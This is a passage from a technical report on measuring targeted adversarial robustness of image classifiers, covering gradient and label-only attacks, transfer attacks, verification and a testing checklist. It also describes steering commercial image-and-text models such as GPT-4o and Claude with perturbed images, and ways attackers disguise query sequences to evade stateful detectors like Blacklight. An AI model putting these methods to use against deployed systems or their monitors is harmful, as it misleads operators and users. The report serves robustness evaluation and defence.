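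Step size can have a large effect even when an attack seems to be working. Croce and Hein ran a fixed-budget L-infinity attack on a defended CIFAR-10 network after scaling down its logits. Robust accuracy was 12.9% with steps of a tenth of the budget and 2.5% with steps of half the budget.

One setting may also not suit every image. On the digit network with provable robustness, Brendel-Bethge's median targeted norm was 1.79 when Pintor and colleagues tuned the attack for each image, but 5.31 when they used one setting for all images. FMN's rose only from 1.85 to 2.41. Testing several settings on a small sample can show whether the best one varies between images. If it does, each image should have its own setting.

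**Restarts.** In Matyasko and Chau's tests, running 100 restarts instead of 10 took eight times as long. It reduced the average norm by about 5% on the digit network trained on L-infinity attacks and made no difference on the ordinary one. Ten restarts are therefore a sensible start for a robust classifier, and one or two may be enough for an ordinary one. If the last few restarts still find smaller changes, more are needed.

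DDN and ALMA normally start from the original image without randomness, so running them again with the same settings gives the same result. To check that result, an assessor has to change the settings or use another attack.

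## Attacking without access to the model's gradients

All the attacks described so far need the model's weights, which an outsider rarely has. Some outsiders can submit images and see a score for each class, while others see only the top label. Someone with no access can attack a similar model of their own and hope that the altered image also fools the target model.

An assessor should still start from the distance measured with full access, because an attacker without that access can come close to it with enough queries. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's top label. In targeted runs, its L2 norms were about 5% larger than the Carlini-Wagner attack's on CIFAR-10, 16% larger on MNIST and 32% larger on VGG-19, an ImageNet network. (The paper reports squared distances, so these percentages come from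 their square roots.) In untargeted runs on VGG-19, its perturbations were 29% smaller than Carlini-Wagner's.

On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million forward passes per image, while the Carlini-Wagner attack used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. An attacker without gradient access who can make fewer queries has to change the image more. After 20,000 queries, a well-known label-only attack reaches a chosen ImageNet class with a change whose L2 norm is about 11, compared with about 1 for a white-box attack.

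The assessor therefore needs a second figure, the size of the smallest perturbation an outsider could find within the number of queries the system would allow. A prudent assessor would assume that this outsider sees the top label, has several accounts and can download models similar to the one under test.

### Searching with labels alone

Like Brendel-Bethge, the Boundary Attack starts from an image that already has the target label. It takes a small random step that stays at the same distance from the original image, then a small step towards the original. It keeps the new image only if the label is still the target. The attack adjusts the step size until about half of the random steps keep the label, the rate expected beside a flat boundary. Each rejected step uses a query and contributes nothing to later steps.

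HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, introduced, also uses the failures. Each round has four steps:

1. Bisect the line between the current image and the original to find the boundary, and keep the image just on the target's side.
2. Add many tiny random changes to this image, one at a time, and record whether each result has the target label.
3. Average these changes, counting the ones that lose the label as negative. The average points roughly at a right angle to the boundary, into the target's region.
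4. Move in that direction, halving the step until the image keeps the target label.

In the three-class example, suppose the search starts from the change (2, 0), which gives the image the label T. Bisection stops at (1, 0), where A and T tie. The direction at a right angle to that boundary is (0.6, 0.8) and the first step has length 1, so the change becomes (1.6, 0.8). The next bisection ends at (0.6, 0.3), the exact answer. This starting point is lucky. The attack needs no special term for class B, because a probe counts as a success only if T beats every other class.

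With two pixels, a handful of probes is enough to find the direction. With 150,528 pixel values, the estimate is very poor. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, give a formula for its quality when the q probes are at right angles to each other:

average of cos² = (1 + 2(q − 1)/π) / d

Here d is the number of pixel values and cos is the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions. HopSkipJump uses 100 probes in its first round, for which the formula gives a typical cosine of 0.14 on a CIFAR-10 photograph but only 0.02 on an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 on the ImageNet photograph would take about 59,000 probes for a single step. The attack still makes progress because it checks every step, but the progress is slow.

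Later attacks are designed to make more progress per query. QEBA (2020) reduces d by drawing its probes from a smaller space, such as smooth, low-frequency changes. AHA (2021) uses the results of earlier queries to guide the search, and CGBA-H (2023) searches along a semicircle towards the original image. Xu and colleagues' attack, ARS-OPT, searches for the direction from the original image that reaches the target class's region in the shortest distance. It adds momentum, so each step also depends on the steps before it.

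Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, save queries at the start instead. Their attack, TEA, blends the target photograph towards the original but mostly preserves its edges, since edges help a classifier recognise the object. When this stops working, they switch to CGBA-H.

Some recent attacks are untargeted, so any misclassification counts as success. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes one. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe another in *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack*, where they also try to reduce the number of changed pixels.

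### Distance against number of queries

Chen and colleagues measured HopSkipJump's median L2 norm at several query budgets. The CIFAR and ImageNet networks here are ResNets.

| Images | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Any error | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| MNIST | Chosen class | 3.26 | 2.24 | 1.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | Any error | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Chosen class | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
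| CIFAR-100 | Any error | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | Chosen class | 6.12 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet | Any error | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet | Chosen class | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On small images, an attacker without gradient access can use a few thousand queries to find perturbations close in size to those from white-box attacks. On ImageNet, a norm of 10.95 corresponds to changing every pixel value by about 7 grey levels out of 255, and a norm of 71.99 to changing it by about 47. The ImageNet medians come from only 100 photographs.

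Newer attacks have narrowed the gap. Xu and colleagues tested them on another network, Inception-v4, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They report mean L2 norms, which are not directly comparable with the medians above.

| Attack | Any error, 10,000 queries | Chosen class, 2,000 | Chosen class, 10,000 | Chosen class, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 11.65 | 79.00 | 32.95 | 19.52 |
| QEBA | 3.66 | 58.31 | 18.00 | 9.25 |
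| AHA | 8.52 | 54.12 | 16.49 | 8.12 |
| CGBA-H | 4.10 | 56.32 | 20.00 | 11.56 |
| ARS-OPT, reduced probe space | 3.92 | 59.15 | 15.37 | 7.38 |
| The same, guided by two other networks | 3.45 | 55.28 | 15.31 | 8.33 |

The last row adds gradients from two other networks that the attacker has. They helped a targeted attack a little at the start, but after 20,000 queries it was doing slightly worse than without them. The target was always the next class in ImageNet's numbering. Neighbouring numbers often belong to similar objects, so random targets might be harder.

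Swaminathan and Akgün say that practical limits often range from a few hundred queries to fewer than a few thousand. On ResNet-50, their attack, TEA, had a median targeted norm of 41 after 1,000 queries, 18 after 5,000 and 4.0 after 20,000. A norm of 41 is equivalent to a change of 27 grey levels per value, which anyone comparing the two pictures would notice. AHA reached 52, 18 and 6.4 in the same test. HopSkipJump was still at 80 after 20,000 queries, although Chen and colleagues had reached 10.95 with it on the same kind of network. HopSkipJump was probably not working properly in this test, so TEA's lead over it is weak evidence of TEA's strength.

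### Why a chosen class takes more queries

Targeted attacks need larger perturbations than untargeted ones, and the gap grows with the number of classes. After 20,000 queries, the norm of HopSkipJump's targeted perturbations was 1.3 times that of its untargeted ones on MNIST, 1.6 times on CIFAR-10, 4.8 times on CIFAR-100 and 13 times on ImageNet.

Part of this gap would remain with unlimited queries, because the targeted distance is larger than the untargeted one. When the Boundary Attack ran to convergence on VGG-19, the norm of its targeted perturbations was about 5.8 times that of its untargeted ones. The factor of 13 was measured on a different network, but the comparison suggests that much of it arises because the search stopped before converging.

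Targeted attacks are harder partly because of where they start. An untargeted run can start from the original image with just enough random noise added to cause an error. Noise almost never produces one particular class out of a thousand, so a targeted run starts from an unrelated photograph, far from the original. Chen and colleagues add that this can trap the search in a poor local minimum. Swaminathan and Akgün also describe the regions of individual target classes as narrower and more isolated, which makes it easier for a step to leave them.

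### Trying an attack on another model

A transfer attack requires no queries to the model being attacked, called the victim. The attacker computes the change on a model they have, called the surrogate, and submits the altered image to the victim.

A minimum-norm example is poorly suited to this, because it lies just past the surrogate's boundary and the victim's boundary is somewhere else. In the linear case with two classes, suppose that the victim's boundary is at a distance D from the original image, and that the shortest routes to the two boundaries form an angle θ. An attacker who moves along the surrogate's shortest route has to travel

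D / cos θ

to fool the victim. If the cosine is 0.5, the change has to be twice as large as the victim's own minimum. A perturbation that stops at the surrogate's boundary will usually fall short.

Experiments are consistent with this account. *TREND* (2020) found that DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack with its confidence parameter κ set to 0 transferred less readily than a fixed-budget attack. Raising κ improved transfer but enlarged the change. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) likewise attributes the weak transfer of minimal changes partly to differences between the models' boundaries. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested attacks in real computer-vision settings and found that transfer was closely related to the L2 norm of the change but not to its L-infinity norm.

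Targeted attacks are even harder to transfer than untargeted ones, because the image has to reach the chosen class's region in a model the attacker has never seen, rather than just leave the correct class's region. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) notes that two models fooled by the same image may give different wrong answers.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in their benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They computed attacks on ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The table averages the attacks' success rates over seven other models without defences.

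| Method | Any error | Chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| STM | 79% | 15% |
| DeCoWA | 82% | 26% |
| BSR | 84% | 27% |
| L2T | 85% | 78% |

All four methods compute gradients on altered copies of the image, for example with blocks shuffled or the style changed, so that the perturbation depends less on the details of one network. L2T searches for the best combination of alterations at each step and almost closed the gap. The targeted runs had 300 steps and the untargeted ones only 10, so targeting a chosen class is harder than these columns show.

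Wang and colleagues rank the method from *Everywhere Attack* (2025) first among targeted methods of this type, but in their own results L2T scores much higher, with 57% over all 13 models tested compared with 41% for the *Everywhere Attack* method.

Attacking several surrogates at once doesn't always help. Images made with a basic attack on four convolutional networks together fooled four vision transformers, a different type of network, between 32% and 68% of the time. The same kind of attack aimed at a chosen class succeeded on at least 98% of images for three of the four surrogates, but on fewer than 1% for each transformer.

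Defences also affect the two goals differently. Against a model trained on attacked images, L2T's success rate was 49% for causing any error and 0.2% for producing a chosen class. The 49% overstates the attack's effect. Even the weakest methods scored about 40% on that model, which suggests that it misclassifies many unaltered photographs. A defence that tries to remove the perturbation before classification barely helped, and L2T still produced the chosen class 87% of the time.

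These rates are little help in estimating minimum distance. A budget of 16/255 on a 224-by-224-pixel photograph allows a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 24, about 25 times the white-box targeted distance that Chen and colleagues cite for ImageNet.

### Steering commercial image-and-text models

Commercial models that accept images and text can describe a picture in free-form text and have no fixed list of classes, so the targeted distance defined earlier doesn't apply. An attacker tries to make the model describe something that isn't in the picture. The description can match the attacker's target fully or partly, so any success rate depends on how close a match the researchers required.

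In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report success rates above 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Their images also transferred to versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7. They found that the perturbations in earlier failed attacks resembled uniform noise, with no clear trace of the intended object, and that the commercial models ignored or misread them. Concentrating the perturbation on the important regions of the image worked much better.

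*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, to build perturbations that work across many images. With an L-infinity budget of 16/255, the perturbations steered Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the chosen answer 80% of the time, GPT-4 64% and GPT-4o 54%. Four earlier methods succeeded 4% to 9% of the time on Claude 3.5. GPT-4 detected 10% of the new attack's altered images, and GPT-4o detected 24%.

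Attacks meant only to cause an error are tested and measured differently. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) measured how often five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still classified an image correctly. Their average accuracy fell from 79% on unaltered images to 57% under the best earlier attack, and the paper's own method reduced it by more than a further 9%. The models already misclassified 21% of unaltered images, so the raw error rate under attack overstates the attack's effect.

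Most of this work fixes an L-infinity budget instead of minimizing the norm, so it doesn't show how small a change would have been enough. The models tested are also no longer the newest. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) argues that earlier attacks transfer weakly to other models because they rely too heavily on the surrogate's final layer. The 2025 rates may therefore not carry over to current systems, but they do show that keeping the weights secret didn't protect the models of that time. This report later covers attacks on how such models read documents.

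### Limiting and monitoring queries

Limiting the rate of queries gives little protection by itself. Chen and colleagues mention a large cloud service that allowed 1,800 image requests a minute, so 20,000 queries would take about 11 minutes. Capping the total number of queries protects better, since a targeted change to an ImageNet image is still conspicuous after 1,000 queries. But an attacker can get around a per-account cap by using several accounts.

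Requiring standard image files may also make these attacks harder. HopSkipJump sets the size of its probes to the current distance divided by the number of pixel values. At a distance of 40 on a 224-by-224 photograph, each probe has an L2 norm of about 0.0003, and rounding to whole grey levels would make nearly all the probes identical. The published query counts may therefore be too low for an attacker who has to upload standard files. Larger probes would still differ after rounding, but Chen and colleagues' guarantee for the estimated direction weakens with the square of the probe size.

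Such closely related queries are also easy to recognise. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed storing past queries and looking for sequences of similar ones, a method that readily detected the attacks of the time. *Blacklight* (2020) does this by comparing compact fingerprints of the images. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Blacklight reduced the success of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

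Those results came from attackers who did not try to avoid detection. The 2019 paper also introduced "query blinding", a general strategy for disguising a sequence of queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes later attacks that adjust the direction and size of their steps so that no two queries look too similar. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) cites a known label-only attack that gets past Blacklight.

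A stricter similarity threshold would flag more attackers but also more honest users. The 2026 paper gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are nearly identical for innocent reasons. An operator whose customers normally send unrelated photographs can use a much stricter threshold than one who analyses video.

A monitor can also look for repeated queries on which the top two classes have nearly equal probabilities. This is suited to detecting label-only minimum-norm attacks, which spend most of their queries near the decision boundary. However, an attacker who has reached the boundary may already be close to a successful image, so the alarm can come too late. Query monitoring does not detect transfer attacks, in which the first image the system receives may be the finished adversarial image. An assessor should therefore test transferred images separately, even if the monitor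 stops every label-only attack.

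## Checking that the reported minimum is close to the true one

An attacker limited to a few queries usually finds a larger perturbation than one who has the model's weights, but a white-box attack can also miss the smallest perturbation. If an attack returns a perturbation with a norm of 2.2, the targeted distance could be 2.1 or 0.2, and the attack's output doesn't show which.

### Upper and lower bounds

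The norm of a successful perturbation is an upper bound on the targeted distance. A lower bound is a size below which no perturbation produces the target class. It requires a proof because it also covers perturbations that no attack has tried.

In the three-class example, class A leads the target T by 3, and this lead shrinks by at most 5 per unit of distance, so no perturbation shorter than 3/5 = 0.6 can produce T. DDN can converge to a perturbation of length about 0.682. The true minimum distance must lie between 0.6 and about 0.682, and it is 0.671.

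A claim that a classifier is safe requires a lower bound on the minimum distance. But as Carlini and Wagner note, lower bounds are much harder to obtain in practice, so most published distances are upper bounds. A weak attack can only overstate the minimum distance, so testing more images doesn't average the error away.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of a weak attack making a model look safe is defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed as a way to protect any neural network classifier. It has four steps:

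1. Train a network, called the teacher, while dividing its logits by a constant T (the temperature) before the softmax.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. An image of a 7 might get 80% for 7 and 20% for 1.
3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce these probabilities, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network with T set to 1.

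These softer labels were meant to reduce overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie. Distillation mainly made the logits larger. During training, the network learns logits about T times larger, which compensates for the division by T, and they stay large when T is set back to 1. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of a network's logits added up to 482 on average with T at 100, compared with 5.8 without distillation.

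Logits this large make the gradients vanish. If the target class's logit trails the top one by 5, as it might in an ordinary network, its probability is just under 1%, and an attack can measure how each pixel affects it. If it trails by 500, the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores both the probability and its gradient as zero, and the attack has no direction to follow.

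The original evaluation used an attack that changes a few pixels at a time and stops after 112. On MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at temperature 1 to 24% at temperature 5 and 0.5% at temperature 100.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) repaired this attack in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They divided the logits by T before the softmax, which restores the gradients without changing any label, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. On a distilled network, the repaired attack reached the chosen class for 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded for 86% of images and changed 45 pixels. The comparison isn't entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, but there is no sign in it that distillation helped.

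Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which uses the logits directly, succeeded on every image. The table gives the average L2 norms of its perturbations with and without distillation, taken from their longer paper.

| Images | Target | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Easiest | 1.36 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | Random | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | Hardest | 2.60 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Easiest | 0.17 | 0.36 |
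| CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hardest | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That is fair for the digits, where the norm rose by 12% to 25% and raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had no consistent effect on it. On CIFAR-10 the norm roughly doubled, but a norm of 0.60 spread evenly over a photograph still changes each colour value by only about three levels out of 255.

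Part of the increase on CIFAR-10 may also come from the attack failing to find the smallest perturbation. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on similar networks, targeting the class with the lowest probability. The perturbations it found had an average L2 norm of 0.84 without distillation and 2.07 with it. An iterative attack designed for the L-infinity norm should find perturbations with a larger L2 norm, and without distillation it did, averaging 1.07. With distillation it averaged only 1.54, so the Carlini-Wagner average for the distilled network was at least a third above the true minimum.

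Another way to test a defence, without using its gradients, is to attack it with adversarial examples made on an unprotected model. Carlini and Wagner made such examples on an ordinary digit network with the confidence parameter κ set to 40, and nearly all of them also fooled a network defended by distillation. If these examples succeed where direct attacks on the defended network fail, the direct attacks are missing adversarial examples that exist.

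### A successful attack can stop too far away

Perturbations much larger than necessary are easier to overlook when the attack usually succeeds, whereas a low success rate at least gives people a reason to ask why the attack fails.

This happened in Pintor and colleagues' targeted tests on the digit network trained to resist L-infinity attacks. The median L2 norm was 6.97 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 1.89 for FMN, so an assessor who ran only the Carlini-Wagner attack would have overstated the median distance by a factor of at least 3.7. Moving a 20-pixel white stroke sideways by one pixel takes a norm smaller than 6.97, so the network would have seemed to resist any change that a person would overlook.

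The Carlini-Wagner attack showed two warning signs: it settled so slowly that its norm was probably still falling when the run ended, and it depended heavily on its settings. The figure of 6.97 comes from choosing the best settings for each image. With the same settings for every image, Pintor and colleagues give no median for this attack. They count a failed run as an infinite distance, so an attack that fails on more than half of the images has no finite median. Leaving out failures would have hidden this, because the average would cover only the images on which the attack worked.

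The lower figure is an upper bound too, and Brendel and colleagues' 1.70 suggests that it was still somewhat too high.

### Scoring an attack against the best known result

The true distance is usually unknown, so a practical substitute is to compare each attack with the best result that any attack has found. AttackBench does this for untargeted attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises its results for 102 attacks on nine networks.

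For each image, AttackBench keeps the smallest perturbation found by any attack in the pool. Plotting the resulting robust accuracy against perturbation size gives a best-known curve, and each attack also has a curve of its own. The closer the two curves are, the better the attack. Scionis and colleagues write the score as:

optimality = (ρ₀ε* − A) / (ρ₀ε* − A*)

Here ρ₀ is the accuracy on unaltered images, ε* is the perturbation size at which the best-known curve reaches zero, A is the area under the attack's own curve up to ε*, and A* is the area under the best-known curve. A perfect score is 1, or 100%. AttackBench calls the score for one model local optimality and averages it over all models to get global optimality.

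Suppose two attacks, P and Q, run on four correctly labelled images. The area is the average distance, with any distance above ε* = 2.0 counted as 2.0.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack P | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.050 | 97% |
| Attack Q | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.150 | 87% |
| Smallest found | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.025 | 100% |

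Attack P scores 97% although its distance is 14% too large on image 2 and 25% too large on image 4. The error on image 4 doesn't affect the score because the area stops at 2.0. An attack can also score high despite sizeable errors on a large set of images. For example, if the average smallest distance is a quarter of the largest one, an attack whose distances are all 10% too large still scores about 97%.

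The benchmark also exposed faulty software. On CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues found that APGD had an optimality of 90.9% in one public library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Some attacks crashed because of bugs. Anyone who uses an attack from a library should therefore test the code before trusting the distances it reports.

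### Combining attacks under a fixed budget

No single attack is best on every image, so combining several makes sense. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a method for deciding how many queries to give each attack. They ran a pool of minimum-norm attacks on 1,000 images for each of their 30 defended models and each norm. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the block of queries that raises the average optimality most per query. They used 17 of the models to choose the combinations and the other 13 to test them. The budgets were 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 forward and backward passes per image.

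For the L2 norm, the average optimality on the 13 test models rose from 98.8% with 4,000 queries to 99.6% with 12,000. The combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models at every query budget. The exception was a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist L0 attacks, where AutoAttack scored 99.99% and the 12,000-query combination 99.95%. The biggest gain was on an ImageNet model, where AutoAttack scored 93.7% and the combination 98.4%.

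AutoAttack works at one fixed perturbation size, so Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten sizes and interpolate linearly between the results. At AutoAttack's usual size, where no interpolation is needed, the L2 combination did at least as well on all 13 models. On the ImageNet model just mentioned, AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly labelled and the combination left 15.5%. For L-infinity, however, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average at its usual size.

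Runs aimed at particular classes used none of the 4,000-query L2 budget, 2,200 queries of the 8,000-query budget and 4,700 of the 12,000-query budget. By the algorithm's selection criterion, they were evidently worth including once the options that use fewer queries were in place. The study doesn't separate their effect from that of the extra restarts, so the rise in optimality can't be attributed to them alone.

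Since these runs accept any misclassification, the 2026 study measures untargeted distance, as AttackBench does, and an attack with a score of 99% could still be poor at reaching one particular class. A targeted version would need to:

- fix a harmful target class t for each image before any attack runs
- count a perturbation only if the classifier labels the result t
- keep the smallest such perturbation for each pair of image and target
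- plot the share of images that the attacks have not turned into t at each size
- choose the split of queries again using these curves, and test it on other models and targets

Scionis and colleagues' solvers can all aim at a chosen class, so the main extra cost is computation.

The attacks in a pool can also share a weakness, in which case the best-known curve is wrong and they can all score close to 100%. The 2026 pool contains only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that it doesn't faithfully test defences that hide gradients. If every attack had relied on the softmax, the pool might have made a defence like distillation look stronger than it is.

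### Exact answers for small networks

For a very small network, a computer can find the true minimum and prove that no smaller perturbation works. Once it fixes which ReLUs output zero, the network is linear and the problem is easy, but 50 ReLUs allow up to about 10¹⁵ combinations. A verifier can rule out large groups of combinations at once, but the worst case remains hard. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether a targeted attack of a given size exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The proof uses the fact that these networks can represent any Boolean formula.

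Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a verifier called Reluplex to check how close the Carlini-Wagner attack comes to the true minimum distance. Reluplex takes a distance and either finds an image with the target label within it or proves that none exists. They started from the distance the attack found and used binary search to narrow the range containing the true minimum to 0.001. They tested a digit network that was 97% accurate despite having fewer than 100 hidden neurons, and an adversarially trained version of it (trained on attacked images), on ten digits with all nine wrong targets each.

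| Network and norm | Cases solved | Attack's average distance | True average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

On average, the attack came within about 12% of the true minimum for L-infinity and about 6% for L1, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. The errors also tended to occur together. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact distances were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's, because gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest solution for most targets. Random restarts didn't help much. Starting with a small step towards the true solution did help, but that requires already knowing the solution.

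These results may overstate how close the attack comes to the true minimum, because they cover only the cases the verifier solved before running out of time. On the ordinary network, the attack's average L-infinity distance was 0.042 for the solved cases but 0.063 for all 90, so the solved cases were easier to attack. There are no L2 results, because an L2 limit is quadratic and Reluplex accepts only linear constraints and ReLUs.

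Comparisons between models can be more accurate than the distances an attack reports. On the 35 L-infinity cases solved for both networks, adversarial training raised the true distance by a factor of 4.2 and the distance the attack found by a factor of 4.3. The comparison is accurate only when the attack overestimates the distance by a similar proportion on both models, which was far from true in Pintor and colleagues' tests.

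Using several attacks reduces the error. Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and compared the closest result with the exact untargeted distance. The average overestimate was between 2.04% and 4.65%. The attacks' results also predicted the exact distances almost perfectly (R² above 0.99), so the error was consistent. This is encouraging for similar networks, but it is weak evidence about large models or defences that disrupt gradients.

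Errors in the reported minimum matter most when the true minimum is close to a chosen limit. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared an exact method with PGD, a standard fixed-budget attack. The exact method found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD did, and PGD was far more likely to miss one when the true minimum was close to the budget.

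Exact methods still don't scale to large models. *E-Globe* (February 2026) compared its verifier's bounds with an exact solver's on only ten digit images. Other methods, such as randomised smoothing, prove lower bounds for larger models, but these bounds can be far below the true distance.

### Estimating a lower bound with CLEVER

Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER, a score that works on large networks and doesn't depend on any attack. It uses the same reasoning as the bound of 0.6 in the three-class example. For a target t, it divides the original class's lead over t by the steepest slope of that lead within a ball around the image. If the slope is correct, the result is a true lower bound on the targeted distance, because the image can't receive the label t until that lead falls to zero.

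The steepest slope of a neural network is unknown, so CLEVER estimates it. It measures the gradient at 1,024 random points, keeps the largest value and repeats this 500 times. It then fits a distribution to the 500 maxima and uses the distribution's upper limit as its estimate. If the samples miss a small region where the slope is twice as steep as the estimate, the score is twice the bound it is meant to estimate.

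The score isn't a reliable lower bound, because in Weng and colleagues' own results it sometimes exceeded the distance at which an attack had succeeded. For 23% of images on Inception-v3 with random targets, the score was larger than the distance achieved by the Carlini-Wagner attack. On two other ImageNet networks, this happened for 2% of images. On a digit network with a modified ReLU, the average score for random targets was 2.57, while the attack's average distance was 1.92.

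Goodfellow (2018) showed in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that the score can fail completely. Gradient masking is any defence that works by making gradients useless to attacks, whether or not its designer intended this. Goodfellow's example rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels before a normal network sees it. The network classifies images much as before, but its output becomes a step function that is flat almost everywhere. The slope at randomly sampled points is therefore zero, and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust. CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, but replacing each jump with a very steep ramp satisfies the theory and gives nearly the same result. The software gives no warning when this happens.

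*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids the vanishing softmax gradients that defensive distillation relies on, and that its many random samples are likely to fall outside small regions of masked gradients. It accepts that layers without a usable gradient, such as the rounding step, remain a concern. CLEVER can still prompt further work, since a score far below the attacks' distances may mean that a better attack exists, but a high score can't establish that a model is safe.

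### A checklist for a targeted distance

1. Count a run as a success only if the classifier gives the final image the label t. Record failures as infinite distances and report how many there were.
2. Test the attack software on a linear classifier with at least three classes, where the exact answer is available.
3. Run several attacks that work in different ways, all aimed at t, and keep the smallest success for each image. Include one that doesn't need the model's gradients, such as a label-only attack or a transfer from an unprotected model.
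4. Restart each attack from different points, including real images of class t, until new runs stop finding smaller changes. Random restarts near the original image are not enough by themselves.
5. Round the altered image to whole grey levels, save it, load it again and measure the distance and label on that copy.
6. Plot the share of images that reach t against perturbation size. With no size limit, the curve should reach 100% if the classifier assigns t to any image at all, since the attack could simply replace the original with that image. If the curve levels off sooner, the attack is failing.
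7. Find out why any attack fails. Dividing all the logits by a constant leaves the true distance unchanged, so if the measured distance falls, the attack was the problem.
8. Repeat the run with more queries. If the distance is still falling, the search isn't finished.

The curves in step 6 can also save computation when comparing two models. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new model if its curve after 4,000 queries lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, because more queries can only lower the new model's curve. However, the established model's curve is also an upper bound, so a stronger attack could reverse the ranking.

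## Reading the result: distances measured in image recognition

An assessor who trusts a measured distance still has to interpret it, because an L2 norm of 1 can be an invisible change to a large photograph or a visible smudge on a small image of a digit. Distances measured on well-known image sets give some idea of what is typical, and studies of human vision show which changes people would notice.

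### Distances on three sets of images

Carlini and Wagner measured distances for targeted attacks on three image sets in 2016, and Rony and colleagues repeated the measurements with DDN in 2018. The table gives average L2 norms on networks with no special defence. Both attacks reached the target on every image.

| Images | Attack | Nearest wrong class | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
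| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner, 2016 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| MNIST | DDN, 2018 | 1.42 | 1.95 | 2.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, 2016 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 2018 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner, 2016 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| ImageNet | DDN, 2018 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 1.22 |

The ImageNet network is Inception v3, and its hardest target is the hardest of 100 sampled classes. The two attacks differ most in that column, where DDN's figure is 45% lower. They were tested on different photographs, but much of the 2016 figure probably came from the search failing to find the smallest perturbation.

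Small differences in distance between papers mean little. When Rony and colleagues trained new networks to the 2016 designs and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on them, the random-target distance was 11% higher on MNIST and 15% lower on CIFAR-10 than originally reported.

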